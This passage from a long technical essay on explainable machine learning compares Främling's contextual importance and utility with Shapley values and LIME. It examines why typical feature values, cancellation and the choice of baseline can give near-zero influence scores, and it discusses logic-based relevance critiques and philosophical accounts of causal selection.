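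Bar charts can hide how small the scores are, because the plotting software stretches the axis to fit the longest bar. Scores of 0.004 and −0.001 then look just like 0.4 and −0.1. Främling noticed this in 2022 with the function 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ at (0.5, 0.5). The Shapley estimates were 0.007 and −0.021, and the chart looked like a successful explanation although both true values are zero.

The noise comes from the estimates, not from Shapley values themselves. For a linear model, the exact formula gives zero without sampling, so the chart would be blank. This would be less misleading than a chart of noise, but it still wouldn't show that x₁ has four times the weight of x₄.

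LIME's scores in the 2022 test were −0.054 and −0.097. Främling attributes them to random sampling around zero, but some of the departure from zero may be a fixed effect of LIME's bins, which would explain the scores about as well. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for four bins gives about −0.05 and −0.12 if a value at the median falls in the lower of the two middle bins.

The loss is limited to this one instance. The mean size of the Shapley values over 1,000 random instances matched the weights because most of those instances have feature values away from the average.

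Främling also tested a curved function,

f = 0.7x₁ sin(10x₁) + 0.3x₂ sin(10x₂) + x₃² + (2x₄⁴ − 1.5x₄²)

He trained a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, on the data. He then explained the model's output for one instance, which was 0.235, close to the average.

| Feature | CI | CU | Contextual influence | Shapley value | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0.63 | 0.300 | 0.416 | −0.025 | −0.031 | −0.049 |
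| x₂ = 0.63 | 0.128 | 0.416 | −0.011 | −0.015 | −0.021 |
| x₃ = 0.59 | 0.321 | 0.348 | −0.049 | 0.011 | 0.095 |
| x₄ = 0.81 | 0.251 | 0.202 | −0.075 | −0.040 | 0.216 |

The Shapley values and LIME scores are in units of the output, which runs from −0.825 to 2.29, while CI and contextual influence are shares of that range. As a share of the range, the largest Shapley value is only about 1%, although each feature could move the output by 13% to 32%. Främling describes all the influence scores as close to zero, which is fair for the Shapley values but less so for LIME, whose score for x₄ is about 7% of the range.

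The scores for x₃ even have opposite signs, because their baselines differ. The effect of x₃ is x₃², which is 0.35 at x₃ = 0.59. The Shapley value compares this with the average effect, 0.33, so it is slightly positive. Contextual influence compares it with 0.5, the midpoint between the lowest and highest effects, so it is negative. Each sign is correct for its baseline, but a reader who saw only one of the charts couldn't tell that the other baseline reverses the sign.

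### How much do the tests establish?

Främling devised the method, ran the tests and picked the instances. He says he chose average instances for the known functions because they show the contrast most clearly. That choice is reasonable for demonstrating that null explanations exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

If the linear function's four features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about one instance in 600 has all four values within 0.1 of the average, but about 59% have at least one value that close. An explanation would therefore rarely be completely blank, but it would often give some feature a much lower score than its weight suggests.

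CI was also certain to do best on the linear test, because Främling defines the weight as the correct importance and CI is mathematically equal to the weight in this function. The result confirms that the software works and that CI measures what he wants it to measure, but it doesn't show whether people should want that measure.

The tests on real data are harder to interpret because some published numbers are inconsistent. One test uses a model of survival on the Titanic, and another uses the Adult data set to predict whether an American earns more than $50,000 a year. In both, most contextual influence scores are twice what the 2023 formula gives with a baseline utility of 0.5.

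| Test and feature | CI | CU | By the formula | As printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved function, x₄ | 0.251 | 0.202 | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| Titanic, sex | 0.334 | 0 | −0.167 | −0.334 |
| Titanic, age | 0.637 | 0.899 | +0.254 | +0.508 |
| Titanic, parents or children aboard | 0.244 | 0.332 | −0.041 | −0.244 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.520 | 1.000 | +0.260 | +0.520 |

The likely source is the version of the formula in the 2021 and 2022 papers, which doubles the score so that it runs from −1 to 1. The score for parents or children aboard fits neither version. The doubling doesn't affect CI or CU, but it makes contextual influence look closer in size to the Shapley values, or further from them, than it is.

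The Shapley values for the Titanic passenger look wrong as well. The model gave him a 63.6% chance in this test, so his scores should add up to 0.636 minus the average prediction, but they add up to 0.754. Främling concludes that Shapley values seem to exaggerate the role of the boy's age, but this column is weak evidence for that because its total is too high.

In the Adult test, the text and the table are inconsistent about capital gain. Främling writes that the person's capital gain is among the best possible values and is the most important and influential feature. In the table, capital gain has a CI of 0.241, a CU of only 0.218, and a Shapley value of −0.012. Marital status has the highest CI, 0.520, and the highest possible CU. This inconsistency doesn't affect the argument about average instances, which follows from the algebra, but it means the Adult results can't add much support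 to that argument.

### Evidence from other comparisons

Martin Jullum, who co-wrote the 2021 comparison, has also worked on improving Shapley values, which makes his involvement a useful check on Främling's enthusiasm. Främling and colleagues found that contextual influence and Shapley values gave almost identical results for a flower in the Iris data set and similar results for an area in the Boston housing data. They call this agreement comforting for both methods.

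Both instances had predictions far from the average. The model was certain about the flower's species, and it predicted a Boston-area house price of $49,700, against an average of $22,500. Influence methods divide the gap between the prediction and the average among the features, so large gaps like these allow large scores. The agreement is therefore consistent with the criticism, which concerns instances where the gap is small.

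Part of that comparison tested whether explanations matched the model's observed behaviour, using plots of the output against one feature at a time. CI and CU match automatically because they are read from the same curves. A Shapley value averages over many combinations of the other features, so a single curve is a poor standard for judging it.

Other researchers have hardly tested the method against Shapley values. *Black Box Model Explanations and the Human Interpretability Expectations* (2022) applied it to a model of homicide data. The study used only CI because preliminary tests ranked the features identically by CI and CU. The identical rankings are odd because CI and CU measure different things. In Främling's linear test, for example, the CI values ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 while every CU was 0.5. The study also describes CU as the extent to which smaller contexts in the data use a feature,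 which is not Främling's definition.

*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of explanation methods for engineering simulations, describes the method favourably and calls its explanations easier to interpret, but it relies on earlier studies and adds no new comparison. Främling himself co-wrote one of the existing user studies, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain* (2021). That study dealt with medical images, and working with those is very different from reading a list of scores. His 2024 paper still lists user studies of the different kinds of explanation as future work.

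### The choice of range

CI depends on how much the user lets a feature vary. In the linear function, x₁ has a CI of 0.4 if it can range from 0 to 1, but only 0.08 if it can range from 0.4 to 0.6. Both values are correct, but they suit different questions. A lender that wants to know how much the model's output could vary across all applicants needs the full range, while an applicant who could raise her income by at most 10% needs a much narrower one.

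If the limits come from the training data, a single unusual person can set them. Suppose a credit score runs from 0 to 100 and rises by 0.1 points for every €1,000 of income. With 1,000 applicants earning between €10,000 and €110,000, income can move the score by 10 points, so its CI is 0.1. Adding one applicant who earns €510,000 raises the CI to 0.5 for everybody. But if the average income was €40,000, the new applicant raises it by only about €470, which lowers everyone else's Shapley value for income by less than 0.05 points.

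An influence score depends on the comparison group used to define what is typical. Främling's CI doesn't need a comparison group, but it does need limits, so it depends on which cases are extreme. A bar chart of CI values is no more likely to show those limits than a SHAP chart is to show its background data.

### Rare extremes

CI also does not account for how often extreme values occur. In the curved function, the effect of x₄ stays between −0.28 and 0 until x₄ reaches about 0.87, then rises steeply to 0.5. CI includes this full rise for every instance, although few instances have an x₄ value that high. Averaged over 1,000 instances, x₄'s share of total importance is 25.2% by CI and 19.6% by the size of Shapley values.

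The gap is much wider in the Adult data, where most people have no capital gains or losses.

| Feature | Share of importance by CI | Share by average size of Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gain | 29.9% | 14.0% |
| Capital loss | 17.2% | 5.0% |
| Marital status | 10.4% | 22.7% |
| Education | 12.0% | 17.8% |

Främling explains the high CI for capital gain and capital loss by noting that a good value for either greatly raises the predicted chance of a high income. He finds the Shapley result for marital status hard to explain. A likely reason for the result is that marital status varies a lot between the people in the data, so it accounts for many of the differences between their predictions, while a large capital gain affects only a few predictions. Similarly, in the earlier table of yes/no features, two features with the same weight have the same CI even if 50% of people have one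 and 99% have the other, but the average size of their Shapley values differs by a factor of about 25.

### Unrealistic inputs

Changing one feature while the others stay fixed can create people who couldn't exist. If the program explains a decision about a 22-year-old by trying every length of employment in the data, it will run the model on a 22-year-old who has worked for 40 years. The training data contains no such person, so the model's output may be meaningless. As Främling points out, Kernel SHAP and LIME also create unrealistic inputs. But Kernel SHAP averages over many cases, which limits the effect of one strange output, while CI uses only the lowest and highest outputs, so one strange output can determine the result.

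Främling gives three replies. First, he argues that many models stay within their normal output range even for impossible inputs. Random forests, for example, average outcomes from the training data. In his test on the Iris flowers, he used a neural network whose output returns to the mean as the inputs move towards infinity. This protects CI from extremely large values, but an output within the normal range can still be meaningless. A random forest will return an ordinary probability for the 22-year-old with 40 years of work, and that probability will be used to calculate CI.

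In 2020, Främling also suggested discarding samples that are too far from any case in the training data. This would deal with the problem more directly, although someone would have to choose the maximum distance. The 2023 and 2024 papers leave the idea for further research, and the default program still samples without such a filter.

The third reply is that the fault is useful for diagnosis. CI and CU should lie between 0 and 1, so a value outside those limits shows that the model has produced an output beyond its permitted range. A developer can then investigate or correct the model. But an applicant who receives the explanation still needs a number that describes realistic changes.

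### Features that can replace each other

CI can also be zero for features that clearly matter. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁, x₂ or both are true. If both are true, changing either one alone leaves the output at 1, so each feature has a CI of 0, as Främling shows in his table for this function. CU is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

Shapley values don't have this problem here. If each feature is equally likely to be true or false, independently of the other, the average output is 0.75. Revealing that x₁ is true raises the expected output to 1, a change of 0.25, and revealing x₂ afterwards changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be revealed gives each one 0.125.

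| x₁ | x₂ | Output | CI of x₁ | CI of x₂ | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| false | true | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.125 | +0.375 |
| true | true | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.125 | +0.125 |

A potential influence plot for the last row would have no bars, making it a different kind of null explanation. This could plausibly happen with a lender that rejects anyone with a recent default or very high debts. An applicant with both problems would see a CI of zero for each. Each zero correctly shows that fixing only that problem wouldn't change the decision, but together the zeros don't explain why the lender refused.

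Främling handles dependence between features by varying several of them together. His formulas work for any group of features, and he calls a named group an intermediate concept. Changing both x₁ and x₂ from true to false lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the group has a CI of 1 and a CU of 1.

For one Iris flower, Främling found that petal length had a CI of 0.638 for the species Virginica and petal width had a CI of 0.448. Grouped as "petal size and shape", they had a CI of 0.903, more than either feature's but less than their sum. A feature's importance within its group is its output range divided by the group's, so petal length accounts for about 71% of the petal group's range. These shares needn't add up to 100%.

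Grouping features also makes explanations easier to read when a model has many of them. In 2024 Främling used a model that predicts house prices in Ames from 80 features, many of them strongly correlated. In such a model, a single feature may have little importance even when several related features together matter a lot. He grouped the features under names such as "garage", "basement" and "house condition", and a user can open a group to see the features inside it.

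However, grouping doesn't make the inputs more realistic. For numerical features, the program tries all combinations of their smallest and largest values, so for a group of age and years of employment it would test an 18-year-old with the longest career in the data. Grouping also doesn't help with features that can replace each other unless they are in the same group. The program could search for such features, but the number of possible groups doubles with every added feature. Främling prefers groups that match the vocabulary of the person reading the explanation. With such groups, a lender might sensibly put a recent default under "payment history" and high debts under "current finances". If either one alone was enough for a refusal, and nothing else in either group could change the outcome, both groups would still have a CI of zero.

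## When do opposing contributions cancel out?

A score near zero can also come from large effects in opposite directions. If one feature raises the output and another lowers it by a similar amount, their combined score is close to zero. This can also happen with a single feature, because its Shapley value averages its effect over the orders in which features can be added, and the feature may raise the output in some orders and lower it in others. Both kinds of cancellation can occur even when the features have atypical values.

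### Cancellation between features

Patil and Främling (2023), in *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?*, return to the eight-year-old boy on the Titanic, for whom their model predicts a 63.6% chance of survival. They combine some of his features into groups. FAMILY contains the number of siblings or spouses aboard and the number of parents or children aboard, and WEALTH contains cabin class and fare. The table gives the contextual importance (CI) and contextual utility (CU) they report. The other columns are calculated from those numbers, using a baseline utility of 0.5 for contextual influence.

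| Feature or group | CI | CU | Possible fall (points) | Possible rise (points) | Contextual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings or spouse aboard | 0.256 | 0.992 | 25 | 0 | +0.126 |
| Parents or children aboard | 0.244 | 0 | 0 | 24 | −0.122 |
| FAMILY | 0.498 | 0.51 | 25 | 24 | +0.005 |
| Class | 0.212 | 0.698 | 15 | 6 | +0.042 |
| Fare | 0.166 | 0.434 | 7 | 9 | −0.011 |
| WEALTH | 0.388 | 0.526 | 20 | 18 | +0.010 |

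Having no siblings aboard is almost the best value the boy could have, and having no parents aboard is the worst. The two influence scores are large, with opposite signs and nearly equal sizes, so they nearly cancel when combined. Yet different family details could take his estimated chance anywhere from about 38% to 88%.

Patil and Främling write that the near-zero joint influence is correct but would give a "false impression" that FAMILY and WEALTH have no importance for the outcome. They treat this as an example of the general problem with average values. That description fits the group, whose combined effect is about halfway between its worst and best, but not the two family features, which are each at an extreme.

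Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It gives joint influences of 0.08 for FAMILY and 0.04 for WEALTH, which don't follow from the CI and CU values. The older version of the formula, which doubles the score, gives only 0.01 and 0.02. All of these are small compared with the groups' CI values, so the argument still holds. One printout lists a CU of 0.992 for the "parents or children" feature, the same as the row above it, while another lists 0. Only 0 fits the result for FAMILY. It would also explain the score of −0.244 that Främling printed for this feature in his 2023 paper, since the doubled formula gives exactly that number when CU is 0.

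An ordinary SHAP chart would show the two family features as separate bars, so a reader could see both effects unless someone combined the bars. Contributions can also cancel across the whole explanation. In the apartment example, contributions of +€40,000 and −€50,000 left the price only €10,000 below average, so a prediction near the average doesn't mean that every score is small.

### Joint influence and summed influence

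If the features in a group don't interact, the group's influence is the sum of its members' influences. In FAMILY, the two members' influences add up to +0.004, close to the joint influence of +0.005, and their CI values add up to 0.500, close to the joint CI of 0.498. Patil and Främling warn that the sums need not match the joint values when the model isn't linear. In the earlier x₁-or-x₂ model, for instance, two features with a CI of 0 had a joint CI of 1.

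A group's Shapley value can also differ from the sum of its members' values. Suppose a model multiplies three features, the baseline is (0, 0, 0) and the instance is (1, 1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1 only when the last of the three features changes from 0 to 1. Each feature is last in a third of the orders, so each scores 1/3, and the first two add up to 2/3. If we instead treat those two as a single player, there are two players and each is last in half of the orders, so the group scores 1/2.

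The two calculations differ only when an interaction involves at least two members of the group and at least one feature outside it. Opposing contributions can cancel out in both. If one family feature adds 12 points, the other subtracts 12, and they don't interact with anything, the group scores zero either way.

### Cancellation inside one score

Suppose a model has two yes/no features and the following outputs.

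| | Feature 2 = 0 | Feature 2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 = 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Feature 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The baseline is (0, 0) and the instance is (1, 1), so the output rises from 0 to 1.

| Order | Change when feature 1 appears | Change when feature 2 appears |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 first | 0 → 1, or +1 | 1 → 1, or 0 |
| Feature 2 first | 2 → 1, or −1 | 0 → 2, or +2 |
| Shapley value | 0 | +1 |

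Feature 1 has a Shapley value of zero because its two effects cancel. Yet changing it from 1 to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 2, which is half the model's range. Feature 2 receives all of the attribution, although changing it alone would not affect the output.

In a linear model, a typical value gets zero because revealing it leaves the output unchanged in every order. Here, feature 1 differs from its baseline value, and revealing it changes the output in both orders. These changes cancel because the features interact. On its own, feature 1 adds 1 to the baseline output and feature 2 adds 2, so without an interaction the output would be 3. The actual output is 1, so the interaction contributes −2. Each feature gets half of that, and feature 1's share of −1 offsets the 1 it adds on its own. An additive model has no interactions, so changes can't cancel between orders.

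As with typical values, the exact zero depends on the baseline. If we use all four possible inputs as background data, feature 1 scores −0.25 and feature 2 scores +0.25. But changing the outputs slightly can produce a zero again.

### A logical test of relevance

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have built many such models to argue that Shapley values are unsuitable for explaining predictions. Their standard of comparison comes from logic. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang call a set of features S sufficient if fixing those features at the instance's values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the others take. For a model κ and an instance v, this means

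for every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)

S is an abductive explanation if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

One example is a small decision tree with four yes/no features. When all four are 0, the output is 0. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees that output whatever the value of feature 1, and changing any one of those three changes the output. Feature 1 is therefore irrelevant to this output.

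A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features that could change the prediction if their values varied. A feature belongs to some contrastive explanation exactly when it belongs to some abductive one. So changing a relevant feature can help change the prediction, although other features may have to change too.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, give a classifier with only two features. The instance is again (1, 1).

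| | Feature 2 = 0 | Feature 2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 = 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Feature 1 = 1 | 3 | 3 |

Fixing feature 1 at 1 guarantees an output of 3, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant. With all four inputs as background data, the average output is 2.5. If feature 1 is revealed first, the average rises to 3, a change of +0.5. If feature 2 is revealed first, the average rises to 3.5, and revealing feature 1 then lowers it to 3, a change of −0.5. Feature 1 scores zero, the average of +0.5 and −0.5. Feature 2 scores +0.5, because it changes the average by +1 when revealed first and by 0 when revealed second.

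The same cancellation happens in infinitely many models of this shape. If the outputs in the top row are γ and β, with β ≠ γ, feature 1 scores zero whenever both outputs in the bottom row equal (3β + γ)/4.

One weakness of this example is that its outputs are supposed to be classes, and averaging them makes little sense if the numbers 0, 3 and 4 are just names. If we instead explain whether the model chooses class 3, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, feature 1 scores 0.5 and feature 2 scores 0, which is consistent with the logical test.

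Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, acknowledge that critics could call these classifiers artificial, and offer a model that predicts a quantity. Its two features, x₁ and x₂, each range from −0.5 to 1.5. The output is x₁ if x₁ is at least 0.5. Otherwise it is x₂ + 1 if x₂ is at least 0.5, and x₂ − 2 if it isn't. At (1, 1), x₁ alone determines the output, which is 1. If all values are equally likely, the average output is 0.5. Revealing x₁ first raises the average to 1, while revealing x₂ first raises it to 1.5. So x₁ again contributes +0.5 when revealed first and −0.5 when revealed second, and scores zero.

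This removes the objection about class names, though the researchers still chose the model to produce the cancellation.

### How often does it happen?

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an earlier paper by Huang and Marques-Silva, measures how common such cases are across all 65,536 functions of four yes/no features with a yes/no output. Each function has 16 possible instances.

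| Problem | Cases found | Functions with at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 781,696 | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score, ignoring sign, than a relevant one | 105,184 | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 43,008 | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one doesn't | 5,728 | 3.96% |

The percentages can overstate how often the problems occur, because a function is counted even if only one of its 16 instances has the problem. Relevant features with a score of zero appear in at most about 4% of the 1,048,576 total instances. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds a proof that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of features.

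Huang and Marques-Silva trained decision trees on six public data sets and found no relevant feature with a score of zero. But an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 3% to 59% of instances, depending on the data set. They also tested two decision trees published by other researchers, one that diagnoses a disease from symptoms and personal details and one that predicts whether a fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 151 of 768 instances for the first tree and in 82 of 486 for the second.

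For the medical tree, they also report two patients for whom a relevant feature, whether the patient lived in a rural, peri-urban or urban area, scored zero. Both patients had petechiae, small spots caused by bleeding under the skin, which alone were enough to guarantee the diagnosis. The area was relevant because it belonged to another sufficient set, together with age, seizures and headache. But moving either patient to a different area would not have changed the diagnosis, so the area's CI was zero too.

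The simplest yes/no example in the 2023 paper has the same limitation. The model returns x₂ if x₁ is true and x₃ if x₁ is false. When all three are true, x₁ has a Shapley value of zero, although it is relevant. Changing x₁ alone makes the model return x₃ instead of x₂, but both are true, so the output stays the same. A person who read the zero as "changing this alone would do nothing" would therefore be right.

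Relevance is therefore a looser standard than CI, since an irrelevant feature always has a CI of zero but a relevant one may too. The counts include relevant features that can change the output only when other features also change, so they overstate how often a feature with a Shapley value of zero can change the output alone.

The calculations also treat every combination of values as equally likely, so in the medical tree a rare combination of symptoms counts as much as a common one. The 19.7% misranking rate therefore applies to possible inputs, and the rate among real patients could be higher or lower.

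### Are Shapley values supposed to measure relevance?

Huang and Marques-Silva consider an objection to their own argument, that it may not matter that two measures of importance disagree. They answer that an irrelevant feature should have no importance and a relevant one should have some. They support this by proving that the smallest changes that alter a prediction never include an irrelevant feature. In their classifier, anyone looking for such a change could therefore ignore feature 2, despite its score of 0.5.

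Huang and Marques-Silva also appeal to a 2010 statement by Štrumbelj and Kononenko that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. They take this to mean that irrelevant features should score zero and relevant features should not.

The quoted rule doesn't require either result. It gives a score of zero to a feature without influence, but it also allows a feature with influence to score zero. In the Shapley calculation, a feature has no influence only if revealing it never changes the average output, whatever else we have revealed. Revealing feature 2 first does change the average, because the output depends on feature 2 whenever feature 1 is 0, so its score of 0.5 is consistent with the rule.

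The disagreement is partly about which inputs should count. The logical test depends on what would keep or change this prediction, while a Shapley value also averages over inputs that give other predictions. In the classifier with outputs 0, 4, 3 and 3, replacing the 4 with a 5 changes neither the prediction for this instance nor its logical explanation, but the score of feature 1 falls from 0 to −0.375. Someone who wants to know why the model made this prediction could reasonably find that strange.

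### The proposed repair

*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value assigned to each set of features. Instead of the average output, the value is 1 if fixing those features guarantees the same output and 0 if it doesn't. As we add features one by one, the value switches from 0 to 1 exactly once. A feature's score is the share of all orders in which adding it causes the switch.

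Political scientists use the same calculation to measure voting power, by counting how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Adding a feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so a feature's contribution is never negative in any order, and there is nothing to cancel. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The table shows the results for three of the models already described.

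| Model and instance | Feature | CI | Shapley value | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 0, 4, 3, 3 at (1, 1) | x₁ | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Outputs 0, 4, 3, 3 at (1, 1) | x₂ | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| x₂ if x₁ is true, otherwise x₃; all true | x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| x₁ or x₂; both true | x₁ | 0 | 0.125 | 0.50 |

The repaired scores always add up to 1, so they no longer account for the gap between the prediction and the average. They also don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, which is the main thing people read from a SHAP chart.

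For models that predict a quantity, someone must also decide how close two outputs must be to count as the same. In Främling's linear test, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and every feature at 0.5, the exact Shapley values are all zero. If only an identical output counts as the same, all four features must stay fixed, so each gets a repaired score of 0.25 regardless of its weight. If outputs within 0.1 count as the same, the scores become 0.42, 0.42, 0.08 and 0.08. The repair removes the zeros for typical values here too, but the scores depend heavily on the tolerance.

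A slip in the 2025 paper shows how easily the tolerance can change the answer. Its main example has outputs of −0.5, 1.5, 1 and 1, in the same order as before, and the instance is (1, 1). The paper counts outputs up to 0.5 apart as the same and treats feature 1 as the only relevant feature. But 1.5 and 1 are exactly 0.5 apart, so fixing feature 2 would also guarantee the same output, making both features relevant. With any smaller tolerance, only feature 1 would be relevant.

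The new scores can be hard to calculate because the program has to check whether a set of features guarantees the output for every possible input. Létoffé and colleagues therefore suggest a simpler method that runs ordinary SHAP on a yes/no version of the model, which reports only whether the output matches the instance's. On six small decision trees from their earlier work, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 instances, and the simpler method corrected all 43. But those trees were built to show the problem, and the method can still fail because contributions can also cancel out in yes/no models.

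Marques-Silva and colleagues took a different shortcut with a program called nuSHAP, which checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 data sets, scoring each comparison from 0 (no overlap among the top five features) to 1 (a perfect match). The average score was 0.84 for the Iris flower data, 0.37 for the Adult income data and 0.0 for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all the tests.

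That conclusion depends on the definition Létoffé and colleagues use, under which scores are misleading when they disagree with relevance. Neither paper tests what readers take the scores to mean. The sampling also weakens the comparison. For the digits, nuSHAP had about 2,900 sampled images with 784 pixels each. A few pixels could look sufficient only because no sampled image of another digit shared their values, so some of the disagreement may come from gaps in the sample.

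## Is a near-zero score an error or the answer to a different question?

A defender of SHAP can accept the arithmetic behind near-zero scores and still deny that they are mistakes. On this view, an influence score helps answer a specific question: why did the model give this prediction rather than the average one? A feature with a typical value doesn't set the instance apart from the average, so its score should be near zero. By this reasoning, all-zero scores are correct for Främling's linear model with every feature at 0.5, because its output equals the average output and there is no difference to explain.

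Research on how people explain things supports this defence. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) presents this argument, although it also criticises Shapley values. It cites a 2019 review by Tim Miller, who found that people explain an event by contrasting it with one that didn't happen, in the form "Why P rather than Q?" In a Shapley explanation, P is the prediction and Q is normally the average prediction.

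### Oxygen and the fire

An arsonist's fire needs oxygen as much as it needs a match, but people name only the arsonist's act as the cause of the house burning down. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to explain this in *Causation in the Law*. According to *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992), they held that a necessary factor counts as a cause only if it is a voluntary act or an abnormal condition. Other necessary factors are "mere conditions". What counts as abnormal depends on the setting, so oxygen could be the cause of a fire in a laboratory that is supposed to contain none.

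Shapley values reproduce this pattern. Suppose a model outputs 1 (fire) when both oxygen and a spark are present and 0 otherwise, and the instance being explained has both.

| Setting of the background cases | Oxygen | Sparks | Score for oxygen | Score for the spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | always present | 1 case in 100 | 0 | +0.99 |
| Oxygen-free laboratory with hot equipment | 1 case in 100 | always present | +0.99 | 0 |

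Both rows use the same model, and each feature's contextual importance (CI) is 1 in both, provided that the feature's range includes its absence.

Hart and Honoré also noticed that the choice of cause depends on who is asking. A man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips, because he always has the ulcer, while his doctor blames the ulcer, because most people can eat parsnips. In SHAP's terms, the wife uses her husband's other meals as background data and the doctor uses other people.

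Merrick and Taly base their account of Shapley values on this kind of research, including Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's 1986 paper on norm theory, which deals with how people compare reality with its alternatives. Merrick and Taly argue that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference cases. For example, if grading software gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants it compared with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay submitted.

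Some philosophers think people have no good reason to pick out abnormal conditions as causes. John Stuart Mill wrote that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and David Lewis called the practice "invidious discrimination". *Causal selection and egalitarianism* shows how long the full list becomes with the example of sending an email, whose causes would include the Big Bang and the absence of a hungry lion.

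In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) reply that the selection is useful because it directs people to the factors they should try to change. A student who failed a test might have passed if gravity had suddenly weakened or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the second possibility is worth her considering. By the same reasoning, a list of everything that a model's output depends on could make it hard to find the few features that distinguish one applicant from the rest.

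### Where the analogy breaks down

The analogy with everyday causes also provides strong arguments against the defence. Lipton points out that people who leave out a familiar cause don't deny that it is a cause. They assume the listener already knows about it and wants to learn something else. Everyone knows that fires need oxygen, but an applicant usually doesn't know which features a lender's model uses, or how heavily. If the chart shows nothing for income, she can't work out from common knowledge whether the model uses it, or how much it matters.

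Lipton also doubts that a cause has to be abnormal to be worth mentioning. He argues that the parsnips would still explain the indigestion if the man ate them with every meal. But if the man's own meals are the background data, every one of them includes parsnips, an ulcer and indigestion, so the parsnips and the ulcer both get Shapley values of zero, even though he could avoid the indigestion by giving up parsnips.

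That example also weakens the argument from usefulness. Removing the oxygen from a house is a poor way to prevent fires, so people lose little by ignoring oxygen. Other typical values may be much easier to change. The statistics mark of the student described earlier had an influence score of zero, yet extra marks in that course would have helped her most.

Finally, people's idea of what is normal is only partly statistical. Hitchcock and Knobe use "norm" for both what usually happens and what ought to happen. In an experiment they describe, a receptionist runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. Professors and assistants both typically take pens, but only the assistants have permission. Participants agreed that the professor caused the problem (an average rating of 5.2 out of 7) and disagreed that the assistant did.

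Suppose a model predicts a shortage whenever both people take a pen, and each group takes pens equally often in the background data. The two features would get identical Shapley values. An average over past cases contains no information about who was breaking the rules, so it can't reproduce the participants' judgement.

### Is the average the right contrast?

The average can be a strange point of contrast even for someone who wants a contrastive explanation. Kumar and colleagues observe that there may be no possible case with the average output. In the removals example, an applicant can ask why she got 0 rather than 1, but it is hard to see why she would ask why she got 0 rather than the average of 0.9, which nobody ever gets.

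An average score can also be near zero because large positive and negative scores offset each other. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict hourly bicycle rentals from five features and explained a prediction of 210 rentals. The hour of the day had an average score of 3, compared with 47 for temperature. But when they compared the instance with one reference case at a time, the hour had the largest score, ignoring sign, in more than 60% of the comparisons. Its scores were positive against some hours and negative against others, presumably because rentals rise at rush hour and fall at night.

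The defence rests on the assumption that a feature with a score near zero doesn't set the instance apart. Here, the hour did set the instance apart from most of the others, but in different directions. Merrick and Taly warn that such an average "incorrectly suggests that the feature is unimportant", and recommend checking the spread of the comparisons before relying on it.

Merrick and Taly found the same thing in a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. The model gave a low prediction for one highly educated person, yet education had an average score of −0.01. When they sorted the reference cases into groups that gave similar explanations, education scored +0.08 against a group containing 28% of the cases, −0.15 against another with 10%, and −0.47 against a third with 2%.

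Their main remedy is to choose a better contrast. A third model estimated the risk that a borrower would default, and they assumed the lender accepts only the safest 15% of applications. They explained why a high-income borrower with an estimated risk of 0.28 was rejected.

| Feature | Score against all applicants (average risk 0.14) | Score against accepted applicants (average risk 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
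| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Three features that score zero when this borrower is compared with all applicants together account for about 30% of the gap between him and the accepted ones. The first column correctly describes what distinguishes him from the average applicant. But most applicants are also rejected, so it explains poorly why the lender turned him down. Recently opened accounts remain the largest factor by far, so changing the comparison group adds to the original explanation more than it overturns it.

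Changing the reference cases can't eliminate near-zero scores for typical values either. If a borrower's income is typical of accepted applicants, income would score about zero in the second column, no matter how much weight the model gives it.

### What would change the outcome?

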